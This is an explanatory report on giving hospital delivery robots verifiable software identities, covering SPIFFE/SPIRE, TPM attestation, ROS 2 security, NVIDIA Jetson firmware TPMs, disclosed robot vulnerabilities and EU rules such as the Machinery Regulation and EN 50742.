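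The same certificate would do little for the robot itself. It would show that the hospital owns the chip, but the scheme assumes that attackers cannot touch the organisation's machines. Arm's design may offer the lift company something more useful. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) says the evidence can include a description of how well the platform protects its memory against physical attack. A verifier could then trust a robot with strong memory protection for longer between inspections.

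Until such hardware arrives, a robot's signing key is safer in a microcontroller or security chip that never puts it in external memory. Giving each robot its own key doesn't protect the model, because every robot holds the same weights and one successful theft is enough. A maker that worries most about theft could keep its large model in the data centre and put a smaller one on the robot, which would have only the smaller model whenever it lost its connection.

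## Identity and permissions for a robot's software: SPIFFE and SPIRE

A signing key in a security chip identifies the whole robot, but many programs run on that robot. The lift company may want to accept calls from the delivery program and refuse them from the remote-driving program, so it needs to know which program is calling as well as which robot.

The older solution is to put a password or a long-lived key in each program's settings file. Anyone who copies the file can impersonate the program from another computer until somebody notices and changes the key. With three such programs on each of six robots, the hospital would have 18 secrets to install, protect and replace.

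SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards that eliminates these stored secrets. It gives each program a name, called a SPIFFE ID, and a short-lived credential that proves it, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). SPIRE is open-source software that implements the standards. According to *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020), an SVID lasts an hour by default, so a stolen one soon becomes useless.

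### How a program gets its credential

SPIRE consists of a server, which signs credentials, and an agent on every machine whose programs need them. The hospital would keep the server in a locked room and run an agent on each robot's autonomy computer. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE issues credentials on a rented cloud machine, and the steps below adapt that process to the delivery robot.

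1. An administrator writes registration entries on the server. Each entry contains a SPIFFE ID, the machine it belongs to, and selectors, which are the properties a program must have to receive that ID.
2. When the robot starts, its agent connects to the server and checks the server's certificate against keys that the hospital installed beforehand.
3. The agent proves which machine it is running on, a step called node attestation. In return, the server gives the agent an SVID of its own.
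4. The server sends the agent the entries for this robot. The agent creates a key pair for each, the server signs a certificate for the public key, and the agent keeps the results ready.
5. The delivery program asks the agent for its SVID through a local connection, without giving a password.
6. The agent asks the Linux kernel which process is calling and compares that process's properties with the selectors. This is workload attestation. If they match, the agent hands over the SVID and its private key.
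7. The agent replaces each SVID before it expires.

In SPIRE, "attestation" means establishing an identity rather than checking for altered software. A hospital buying robots with "TPM attestation" should ask which of the two it is getting.

### What the TPM methods check

SPIRE uses plugins for node attestation. The simplest uses a join token, a single-use secret that a technician copies to the robot. Other plugins rely on the TPM.

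One method uses the endorsement key, which the chip's manufacturer installs and usually certifies. The server encrypts a random secret so that only a chip that holds both that endorsement key and a particular signing key can recover it. According to documentation from Cofide, a company with its own version of SPIRE, recovering the secret shows that the hardware is genuine and that the signing key belongs to that machine.

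Another method uses a device certificate that the hospital issues for a key inside the robot's TPM. Juneja's *Device & Workload Authentication using TPM, SPIRE & Envoy* describes two challenges in SPIRE's own plugin, which require the agent to prove that it can use the certificate's private key and that this key is in a genuine TPM. The certificate can carry a name the hospital chose, such as "unit 4", and the hospital can revoke it without involving the TPM's manufacturer.

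Neither method checks the robot's software. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, the manual for a commercial SPIFFE product, lists everything the server gets from the device-certificate check. The list includes the certificate's name and serial number and the chip's maker, model and firmware version, but no boot measurements, so a robot with a replaced kernel still passes.

SPIRE accepts custom plugins, so a robot maker could write one that requests a TPM quote. A verifier would appraise the quote, and the server would then record "approved software" as a property of that robot. The registration entry for remote driving could require this property.

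The plugin would also have to repeat the check. Vega explains that SPIRE lets agents renew their own certificates without repeating node attestation because some attestation methods work only once. A robot that passed in March could therefore still be renewing its credentials in December on a different kernel. Requiring a new quote after every restart would catch most such changes.

### Three programs, three names

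A SPIFFE ID starts with a trust domain, the name for all the programs whose credentials lead back to the same root keys. The rest is a path that the administrator chooses. The delivery program on the hospital's fourth robot might have this ID:

`spiffe://hospital.example/robot/unit-4/delivery`

The other programs on that robot would have the same ID with a different ending.

| Program | End of the ID | Example selectors | What the hospital lets it do |
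|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | `navigation` | Account `nav`, service `planner` | Download maps |
| Delivery | `delivery` | Account `delivery`, service `orders` | Call lifts, report deliveries |
| Remote driving | `remote-driving` | Account `remote`, service `teleop` | Connect to the operator's station |

The security company Evertrust also lists the hash of the program's file among the possible selectors. A hash works poorly for ROS 2 programs written in Python, because the kernel identifies the running file as the Python interpreter, so they all have the same hash. Separate user accounts and service names can distinguish these programs. ROS 2 can also load several nodes into one process, which the agent treats as a single caller, so the maker has to put nodes that need different identities into different processes.

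Many robots run all their software under one account. If that account is the only selector, any program on the robot can claim any identity registered there. The consultancy Encryption Consulting warns about this danger. A malicious object tracker, for example, could claim the delivery program's identity and call the lift.

Workload attestation also depends on information from the kernel. An attacker with full administrator rights, such as the one in the Unitree G1 attack, can start a program under any account. Separate identities therefore limit the damage when an attacker takes over one ordinary program, but not when the attacker takes over the whole autonomy computer.

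### A rule for the lift

The lift company would have its own trust domain, perhaps `lifts.example`. To federate, the hospital and the company each publish a bundle containing the public keys of their trust domain, and load the other's. A program that has no bundle for a caller's domain must treat the caller as untrusted, according to the SPIFFE specification. The robot and the lift controller check each other, so the robot can refuse to send its evidence to a fake controller.

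Federation only establishes who is calling. The lift company still has to write the rule for opening the doors, and it could combine identity, job role and attestation result like this:

```
Allow a ride to floor F if:
  1. the SVID is valid under the keys of hospital.example
  2. the ID has the form robot/<unit>/delivery
  3. <unit> has the job role "may call the lift" for floor F
  4. an accepted verifier affirms the firmware and debug state
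     of the parts that stop the robot
  5. the speed limit is at most 1.0 m/s, reported in the last minute
  6. the control mode is "autonomous", reported in the last 5 seconds
  7. the attestation result belongs to the robot that holds the SVID
```

The remote-driving program on unit 4 fails line 2. Suppose unit 6 carries only post between the basement and the ground floor. If it asks for the fourth floor, it fails line 3, even though its software is in order. If somebody raises unit 4's speed limit to 3 metres per second, unit 4 fails line 5 despite having a valid identity and the right job role.

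The job role stays in a separate list, so the hospital can give unit 4 different work without renaming it, and old records still refer to the same robot.

Line 7 stops a doctored robot from presenting its own SVID along with a clean robot's attestation result. Let *pk* be the public key in the SVID, N a new nonce from the lift, and *sk* the attestation key inside the robot's TPM. The robot sends

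τ = Sign(*sk*, N ‖ H(*pk*))

The lift computes H(*pk*) from the SVID it receives and checks τ with the attestation key named in the result. A thief who has copied the SVID and its private key to a laptop fails this check because the laptop cannot produce τ. Line 7 doesn't stop an attacker who relays the whole exchange.

The hospital runs the SPIRE server, so it can issue the delivery ID to any program on any machine. A dishonest hospital could therefore satisfy the first three lines, so the verifier in line 4 should be outside the hospital's control. An intruder could do much the same. Vega warns that someone who breaks into the server's database could register their own programs or add their own keys to the bundle. The SPIRE server would therefore need at least as much protection as the fleet server.

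### ROS 2's certificates and permission files

ROS 2 already gives programs certificates when its security features are on. Each program, or group of programs in one process, has a folder that holds a private key, a certificate and a signed file listing its permissions. When two programs find each other, DDS checks both certificates and enforces the permissions.

| | ROS 2 security | SPIFFE with SPIRE |
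|---|---|---|
| How a program gets its key | Someone puts a file on the robot's disk | The agent checks the process and hands over the key |
| Usual lifetime of a certificate | Years | One hour |
| Permissions | A signed list of topics | None |
| Parties outside the robot | Need a separate arrangement | Covered by federation |

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft proposal for a registry of machine identities, describes another weakness of DDS certificates. They usually come from an authority that the installer created locally. They prove that a program holds a key, but not that the key is stored in tamper-resistant hardware or that the robot runs certified software.

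A bridge between the two systems would fetch each program's SVID from the agent and give it to DDS. SVIDs can be X.509 certificates, the format DDS already uses, but DDS looks up a program's permissions by the name in the certificate's Subject field. SPIFFE stores the ID in a different field and, according to its *x509 svid*, doesn't require a Subject. The bridge would have to get the server to add a suitable Subject, or issue new permission files. Whoever signs those files decides what each program may do, so the signing key shouldn't be on the robot.

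Renewing certificates is harder because ROS 2 programs normally read them at startup, and restarting a motion program every hour is undesirable. The bridge would need a version of DDS that can switch certificates without interrupting speed commands and keep up with changes to SPIRE's root keys.

A simpler design for the delivery robot would keep ROS 2's own security inside the robot and use SPIFFE only for outside connections. One gateway program would hold the delivery SVID and communicate with the lift. The permission files would allow only the delivery program to publish to the topic that the gateway reads. This design leaves long-lived keys on the robot's disk, so the maker should encrypt them with a key that the TPM releases only to approved software.

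### Lost connections

If the agent renews each SVID halfway through its lifetime *L*, a robot that loses contact with the server still has a valid SVID for between *L*/2 and *L*. A thief can use a copied SVID for up to *L*. With a one-hour lifetime, the robot is guaranteed a valid SVID for only 30 minutes after losing contact. Guaranteeing a full eight-hour shift would take a 16-hour lifetime, which would let a thief use a copied SVID for up to 16 hours.

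SPIRE allows a different lifetime for each identity, which eases the problem. The delivery ID can stay at one hour, because a robot out of contact should lose its access to lifts in stages anyway. The navigation ID, which is used only to fetch maps, could last a day. The lift can check an SVID without reaching the hospital's server, because it already has the hospital's bundle.

A hospital with several buildings could also put a server in each one, an arrangement Vega calls nested SPIRE. The lower servers can keep issuing credentials while the top one is down. Putting such a server on the robot would be a mistake, because the server holds a signing certificate that an intruder could use to create other identities in the hospital's trust domain.

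A robot that spends months in storage comes back with expired credentials. With a TPM method, its agent can prove its identity again, whereas with a join token, a technician would have to bring a new one. The agent's stored copy of the server's keys may also be out of date, in which case it can't recognise the real server. *SPIRE Server Attestor TPM*, an experimental project, has the agent recognise the server by the server's TPM instead. Its developers ask people not to use it in production yet.

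### Small controllers and hijacked programs

The SPIRE agent needs a full operating system. In 2020 Vega listed only 64-bit Linux and macOS as supported, and motor drives and safety controllers run neither. These devices don't need SPIFFE IDs, since outside parties don't connect to them directly. Their own keys, through DICE or SPDM, can identify them in the robot's combined evidence. The agent on the autonomy computer shouldn't hold an identity for the safety controller, for the same reason that the autonomy computer shouldn't sign that controller's evidence.

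An attacker who takes over the delivery program while it is running is a more serious problem. The process still has the right account and service name, so the agent keeps renewing its SVID. Short lifetimes limit how long a copied credential works, but they don't stop an attacker who stays on the robot.

The hospital can delete the program's registration entry once it discovers the attack, though the last SVID may remain valid for up to an hour. A list of blocked IDs at the lift would work faster. Until someone notices the attack, the main protection is the rest of the lift's rule, especially the limits that the safety controller reports and enforces. Moving the SVID's key into the TPM would stop the attacker from copying it, but Drake notes that malware on the same machine may still be able to use the chip to sign.

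### What a program may do, and what it will do

*What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t*, published in May 2026 by Teleport, a company that sells access-control software, objects that even perfect proof of a program's identity doesn't show what the program is allowed to do. Vega doesn't dispute this and lists authorisation as outside the project's goals. In Vega's example, a room-booking system has to decide whether this caller may book, whether the room is free and perhaps what time it is. The lift has to make similar decisions. Leaving them to the lift suits the hospital too, because the SPIRE server has no information about lift cars or speed limits.

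Teleport's second complaint, that the standard gives little detail on how a program is registered, is harder to answer. This matters because whoever writes the entries decides which program counts as "delivery". The hospital could require two people to approve each entry, and the lift company could ask for a copy of the change log.

The most important missing feature for robots is delegation. An SVID can prove that the remote-driving program is calling, but not that it is acting for a particular technician until three o'clock. After an accident, investigators would want to know whom the program was acting for and until when. In March 2024 the IETF set up a working group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), to work on identity across several systems. Its work includes a token bound to a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. SPIFFE's *Secure Production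 Identity Framework for Everyone* now lists this token among its credential types. The WIMSE group's existence suggests that the gaps Teleport describes are real, although Teleport has a commercial interest in pointing them out.

A program's identity is even less useful for predicting its behavior. A planner can keep the same SPIFFE ID after its model is retrained, yet drive the robot quite differently. The hospital could add the model's hash to the conditions for an ID, so that a new model needs approval before the planner can get one.

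Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe a related risk in software agents, where each step may be authorised but the sequence may produce a result that nobody approved. The delivery robot is allowed to collect medicines, ride to the ground floor and unlock its drawer for a recipient, but a planner that combines these steps wrongly could offer the medicines to visitors in the lobby. The rule for unlocking the drawer should therefore depend on the robot's location and current order as well as the program's identity.

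### Permanent identities for robots

Kurtz and Krawiecka review how companies manage the identities of machines and software, which they report outnumber human identities by more than 80 to 1. They also report that no integrated framework exists to govern these identities. They recommend SPIFFE for AI agents in companies, but most of the gaps they find concern responsibility. They say most organisations cannot tell what their AI systems have access to or who is responsible when one causes harm. Leased robots would add to the confusion, because when a lease ends, the maker, the leasing company and the hospital may each assume that one of the others has removed the robot's credentials.

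A SPIFFE ID means something only inside its trust domain, so a robot that moves to another hospital gets a new one. Drake's registry would give each robot or software agent a permanent identifier that survives changes of owner, operator and hardware. In the highest of its five tiers, each identity needs a physical TPM with a manufacturer's certificate, and one TPM can never support two identities.

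Enforcing that limit takes care because a TPM can hold several certified keys. The registrar, the organisation that enrols the robot, encrypts a secret so that only the certified chip can use it. The registrar then uses the secret to authenticate a command that makes the chip derive its standard endorsement key again. It accepts the chip only if the result matches the key in the manufacturer's certificate, so presenting a different certified key doesn't yield a second identity.

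This would help a lift company that meets rented or second-hand robots, because the company could look up a robot's past accidents under the same identifier at every site. It would add little for six robots that never leave one hospital. Repairs could also be awkward, because a hospital replacing a robot's main board has to enrol the new TPM before removing the old one. If the old board has already failed, proof of ownership is not enough to recover the identity. The hospital could enrol a physical security token as a backup and keep it in a safe, but anyone who took the token could act as the robot.

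The May 2026 version of the draft had a long section on robots, which proposed that hospitals and other regulated sites admit a robot only if it had a top-tier identity, a named certification and software that matched an approved baseline. This is close to the lift rule above. The October version cuts most of that section and treats measured boot and permission for a mission as separate layers. The registry is also at an early stage. Drake runs the only registrar the draft lists and both services that accept its identities. That registrar does not yet use the new TPM enrolment procedure, which Drake has measured on only four chips.

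*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) comes closer to what a relying party needs. Under this proposal, an AI agent would use hardware to prove that it runs an authorised model and policy without revealing sensitive data, and could have to prove it again when it uses a permission. That would suit a robot that passed a check in the morning and needs to unlock its drawer in the afternoon. The draft dates from April 2026 and was due to expire in October.

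A web search in early December 2026 found no robot fleet that runs SPIFFE, though it could easily have missed a company that uses SPIFFE without saying so. The users Vega names, among them Square, Uber and Bloomberg, are not robot companies. The closest match was *spiffe fog*, a project that grew out of a 2022 student competition and issues SVIDs to small networked computers after a TPM check. A hospital that wanted to try SPIFFE could put the gateway on one robot and have the lift record what its rule would have decided, without yet refusing any rides.

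## What robots on sale provide and what the rules require

Even a trial at one lift needs a robot whose computers can produce attestation evidence. NVIDIA's Jetson modules are a fair example of what a robot maker can already buy, because many robots use one as their autonomy computer and NVIDIA publishes the manuals.

### What a Jetson module supports

*Security*, in NVIDIA's Jetson developer guide, lists secure boot, disk and memory encryption, protected key storage, a trusted execution environment, a firmware TPM, and rollback protection, which prevents reinstalling an older release. In secure boot, as NVIDIA described it for an earlier release, permanent code on the chip checks the boot software using keys in fuses that a maker can write only once.

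The firmware TPM is a program that carries out TPM commands inside TrustZone's secure world. NVIDIA added it with version 6.1 of JetPack, the Jetson software package, and advertised that it needs no extra hardware. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* explains how the program gets a secret that belongs to a single module. In simplified form:

1. The company that prepares the TPMs creates a random 256-bit number *K* for each module, and the factory burns it into the module's fuses.
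2. When the module starts, its boot software computes *S* = KDF(*K*, serial number).
3. The next boot loader derives a seed from *S* and passes it to the secure world through encrypted memory.
4. The secure world combines the seed with the serial number and a second random number, which it reads from an encrypted file. The TPM's endorsement key comes from the result.

Copying the encrypted file to another module doesn't copy the TPM, because the second module has a different *K*. The scheme depends on secure boot, because without it an attacker could install a boot loader that reveals the seed.

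A separate TPM chip comes with a certificate from its manufacturer, but the Jetson's firmware TPM doesn't. The robot's maker, or a contractor, has to obtain certificates for every module and install them during manufacture. NVIDIA also describes a method for issuing the certificate online, but the release the manual covers supports only the factory method. The manual provides for RSA and elliptic-curve endorsement keys, so a robot sold with them will need new keys before large quantum computers are built.

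### From the chip to the robot

The Jetson software sets up the TPM automatically at startup only if the maker has burned the fuses and installed a matching encrypted file, according to NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations*. The engineering company RidgeRun warns in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM in NVIDIA Jetson platforms)* that burning the fuses is irreversible and requires a software package from NVIDIA. If the maker skipped these steps, a robot can contain a module that supports attestation and still have no TPM identity.

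If the maker does all this, the verifier's job is fairly easy. NVIDIA supplies a script that calculates the expected value of register 0 from the boot files (three on its Orin modules, five on the newer Thor). The verifier can check the later boot stages against the TPM's event log, and NVIDIA suggests Keylime for automating the comparison. These measurements cover only the boot software, so the maker would still have to set up IMA or something similar to cover the ROS 2 programs.

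Other chip makers offer similar parts. Texas Instruments' *Linux SDK for AM62L*, the manual for one of its Linux processors, has chapters on secure boot, authenticated boot, disk encryption with a firmware TPM, and post-quantum cryptography.

NVIDIA's security partner SecEdge sells a firmware TPM for Jetson and announced that it had joined NVIDIA's inspection programme for robots and vehicles. The announcement is advertising, and SecEdge names no robot that uses the product. Its development kit can simulate the TPM without burned fuses (*SecEdge SEC-TPM development kits available online now*), which helps programmers but could also let a maker demonstrate attestation on a prototype and leave the fuses blank on the robots it sells.

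Chip documentation can't settle whether a robot's owner may request the evidence. A hospital would have to put these questions to the robot's maker:

- Do the robots you ship have burned fuses, and who holds the signing keys?
- Who issued each TPM's certificate?
- Do the measurements stop at the kernel, or do they include the planner and its settings?
- Can a verifier that we choose send a nonce and get a quote back?
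- Does the safety controller have a key of its own?

A maker that answers yes to the fourth question but no to the last offers attestation of the autonomy computer. This is useful, but it doesn't cover the part that matters most to the lift company.

### Half the robot flaws lack a confirmed fix

The flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026 were mostly more basic than anything attestation addresses. A public database that opened on 2 December collects known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. It comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported the group's first analysis:

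- Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required touching the hardware.
- Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) could be exploited over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- The group confirmed a fix for 127 of those 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety.

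The 8 hardware flaws in the database don't show that robots resist physical attack. Researchers can study networked software more cheaply than they can buy and dismantle robots, so they will publish more software flaws. A flaw with no confirmed fix may also have been fixed. It is harder to attribute the share of robot flaws that need no login to these gaps in the data.

Better evidence about software would not have been enough to secure Shark's robot vacuums. A researcher found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He tested this on two vacuums he owned and gained remote control of the second. On models with a camera, this included the camera. Keeping the certificate's key in a TPM would have made the key harder to copy, but the owner of one vacuum might still have used it without copying it. The cloud service had to stop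 accepting one vacuum's commands for another. SharkNinja fixed the permissions in that service in July, so owners had nothing to install.

The second case was the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without logging in, watch through its cameras and steer it. A related flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix. As with Aethon's TUG server, the robot could have been running genuine software while a stranger drove it.

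Attestation would be more useful for finding robots that still need a fix. Unitree's firmware 1.5.5.0 for the G1, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the UniBLEed attack. An owner of 50 robots could use signed version reports to find any that missed the update, even if malware on one of them falsely displayed the new version number.

Roots of trust can have flaws too. In December, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude had found one in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. Caliptra's developers have since fixed it. A verifier therefore needs to know the version of the root of trust as well as the version of the software above it.

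### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, a robot sold in the European Union will have to identify its own safety software. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that machines must meet before they go on the EU market. It would cover the hospital's delivery robot, but it excludes road vehicles, machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories.

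Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", has five main requirements.

1. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard.
2. Hardware that gives access to safety-critical software needs adequate protection, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in it.
3. The maker must identify the software and data on which compliance depends and protect them adequately.
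4. The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and provide this information "at all times in an easily accessible form".
5. The machine must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration.

A version number on the robot's screen would appear to satisfy the fourth requirement. A printed label would satisfy it only if someone replaced the label after every update, because the information has to describe the software currently installed. The clause does not require a signature, a nonce or a response to a remote query. Malware that controlled the screen could show the right number while running something else, although the maker would then have to explain how its protection under the third requirement was adequate.

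The fifth requirement comes closer to attestation. If someone at the hospital raises the speed limit from 1 to 3 metres per second, the robot must record the change, even if that person was authorised to make it. Under section 1.2.1, operators also must not be able to change settings in ways that could create a hazard. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, so the robot should refuse the change if 3 metres per second would be dangerous there.

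The lift company would get little direct benefit from the robot's safety records, because the regulation gives it no right to see them before a ride or after an accident. Section 1.2.1(f) requires the robot to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload, but solely so that the maker can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, a term that covers some learned systems, the maker must also enable recording of data about safety decisions and keep that data for one year.

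### What the technical standard adds

Laws of this kind leave the details to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standard for section 1.1.9, EN 50742, was in its final vote in October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a guide from IBF Solutions, an Austrian company that sells compliance software.

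EN 50742 calls for secure boot, signed updates, and authentication for access to safety settings such as the maximum motor speed. Logs must be readable, and a maker that uses a binary format has to document it well enough for others to write a converter. If digital recording isn't reasonably possible, a broken physical seal can serve as evidence. An inspector beside the robot can see from a broken seal that someone opened it, but a lift can't check a seal by radio.

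CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft the European standards body sent out for comment, covers a machine's interfaces to external systems but excludes the systems themselves. A fleet server that accepts commands without a login, like Aethon's, would not be covered, though the robot's connection to it would be. The draft also excludes machines installed before its publication.

IBF Solutions describes a requirement that a machine enter a safe state when its safety control system detects altered data. For a press, this normally means stopping, but a delivery robot in a lift doorway would have to move out of the way first.

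### Have the dates moved?

The Machinery Regulation's start date has moved only from 14 to 20 January 2027, through a correction recorded by IBF Solutions. Trade associations for construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials handling wanted the security clauses delayed until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that the hazards of remote access were not new, and that companies that had done nothing so far would not use the extra time either (IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*).

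In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, still gave the January date, as did a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus did, however, remove machines from the direct scope of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

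Makers have had little official help interpreting the regulation's wording. In April the Commission's machinery expert group was still working on a guide, according to its minutes (MEG, 2026). The Commission planned to publish the guide by January 2027, according to *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work. A maker that had to finish its design in 2026 therefore had to guess what "easily accessible" and "adequately protected" mean.

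### Three other rules

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all products with digital elements, including software and robots. It aims to reduce vulnerabilities at the time of sale and make makers take security seriously afterwards. Annex I requires a product to protect its programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised, and to report corruption. This helps a hospital if an outsider alters its robot, but it helps the lift company less, because the hospital is the user and can authorise a higher speed limit. Makers must also draw up a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. This list could help a verifier's owner compile reference values, but it describes what the maker shipped, not what a particular robot is running.

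IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it, and EN 50742 accepts it as an alternative way to comply. IEC 62443-4-2, the part on components, requires the ability to check the integrity of software and settings and to report the results. A TPM quote would be a strong way to do this, but a simpler check that reports to the owner's control system can also comply.

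UN Regulation 156 is the closest existing model for machines that receive updates throughout their lives, although it applies to road vehicles and so doesn't cover the delivery robot. It requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. If a vehicle uses software identification numbers for its approved functions, inspectors must be able to read them electronically, and the carmaker must protect them from unauthorised changes. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

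| Rule | Start date | Does it cover the delivery robot? | Is a version number enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Yes, if the maker first sells it on or after that date | Yes to identify software, if it follows updates. Changes need a log |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 for most duties | Yes | No, the robot must also protect its software and report corruption |
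| IEC 62443 | None, it is voluntary | If the maker or buyer adopts it | No, it calls for integrity checks |
| UN Regulation 156 | July 2022 and July 2024 in the EU | No | Yes, if it is protected and electronically readable |

None of the four obliges a robot to give signed evidence to an outside party.

### Should the law require signed evidence?

The best argument for a legal duty is that the people who need the evidence don't buy the robot. The hospital chooses it and the maker designs it, but patients and the lift company bear part of the risk. A hospital that wants faster deliveries has little reason to pay for a feature that would expose its changes to the speed limit. Unsigned version numbers are least reliable in this case, because the party showing the number may want to hide a change.

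Remote attestation could also help accident investigators. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical accident in which a forklift's AI braking system misses a person and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. Signed evidence could establish which model and settings the forklift was using, but investigators would also need the sensor recordings to work out why the model missed the person.

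Cost is the most obvious objection. The industry's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) estimates that bringing one platform, a shared design behind several products, into line with the new security rules would cost more than €1 million. The listed items total €1.33 million, including €1.2 million to pay six people for two years. Spread over 500 robots, the total is €2,660 each, but over 50,000 it is less than €27. A requirement that costs every maker about the same would therefore favour large makers.

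These figures come from associations asking for a delay, and they cover security compliance in general rather than attestation. Makers will have to do much of that work anyway. On a Jetson, attestation would add certificates, a secure server to prepare them, fuse burning and a list of reference values for every release. A small maker could pay a contractor for the first three, but it would have to keep the list up to date itself.

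Repair is a more serious problem. Once a maker has burned its own keys into the fuses, an independent technician can't replace the early boot software without the maker's signature. If the maker goes out of business, there may be nobody who can sign a fix. A law that requires attestation without dealing with this would push makers towards the lock-in that the IAB warned about. Any law requiring attestation should at least make manufacturers deposit signing keys with a third party, or give owners another way to install and vouch for repaired software. Depositing keys is also risky, because anyone who steals one can sign malware for every robot of that model.

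Old machines limit how much a law could achieve. Many machines last 20 years or more, and the Machinery Regulation lets dealers keep selling robots that reached the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027. If lifts accepted only robots with signed evidence, hospitals would have to scrap working machines. Older robots could instead ride alone, with a sensor at the doors checking their speed.

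There is also little research on which to base a detailed rule. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. The formats for attestation results are still drafts, and a law that named one now might lock in the wrong one.

For these reasons, a general duty on all robots would be a mistake, particularly while so many lack a login. It is easier to defend a narrow duty that applies only to new robots that move among the public and are heavy or fast enough to injure someone. On request, the safety controller would sign its software version, its debug state and the limits in force, along with the requester's nonce. The Machinery Regulation already requires the robot to identify its safety software, so the main additions would be a key, a certificate and a published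 way to make the request. The legal minimum would exclude learned models, application packages and update history, and the owner could choose the verifier for its own doors.

The next review of the Machinery Regulation would be a good time for the EU to consider this. By 20 July 2028 the Commission must report on how the regulation is working, including the requirements in Annex III, and it can propose amendments. Until then, the lift company can get much of the same result through its contracts with hospitals, by offering automatic lift access only for robots whose safety controllers can sign their limits.
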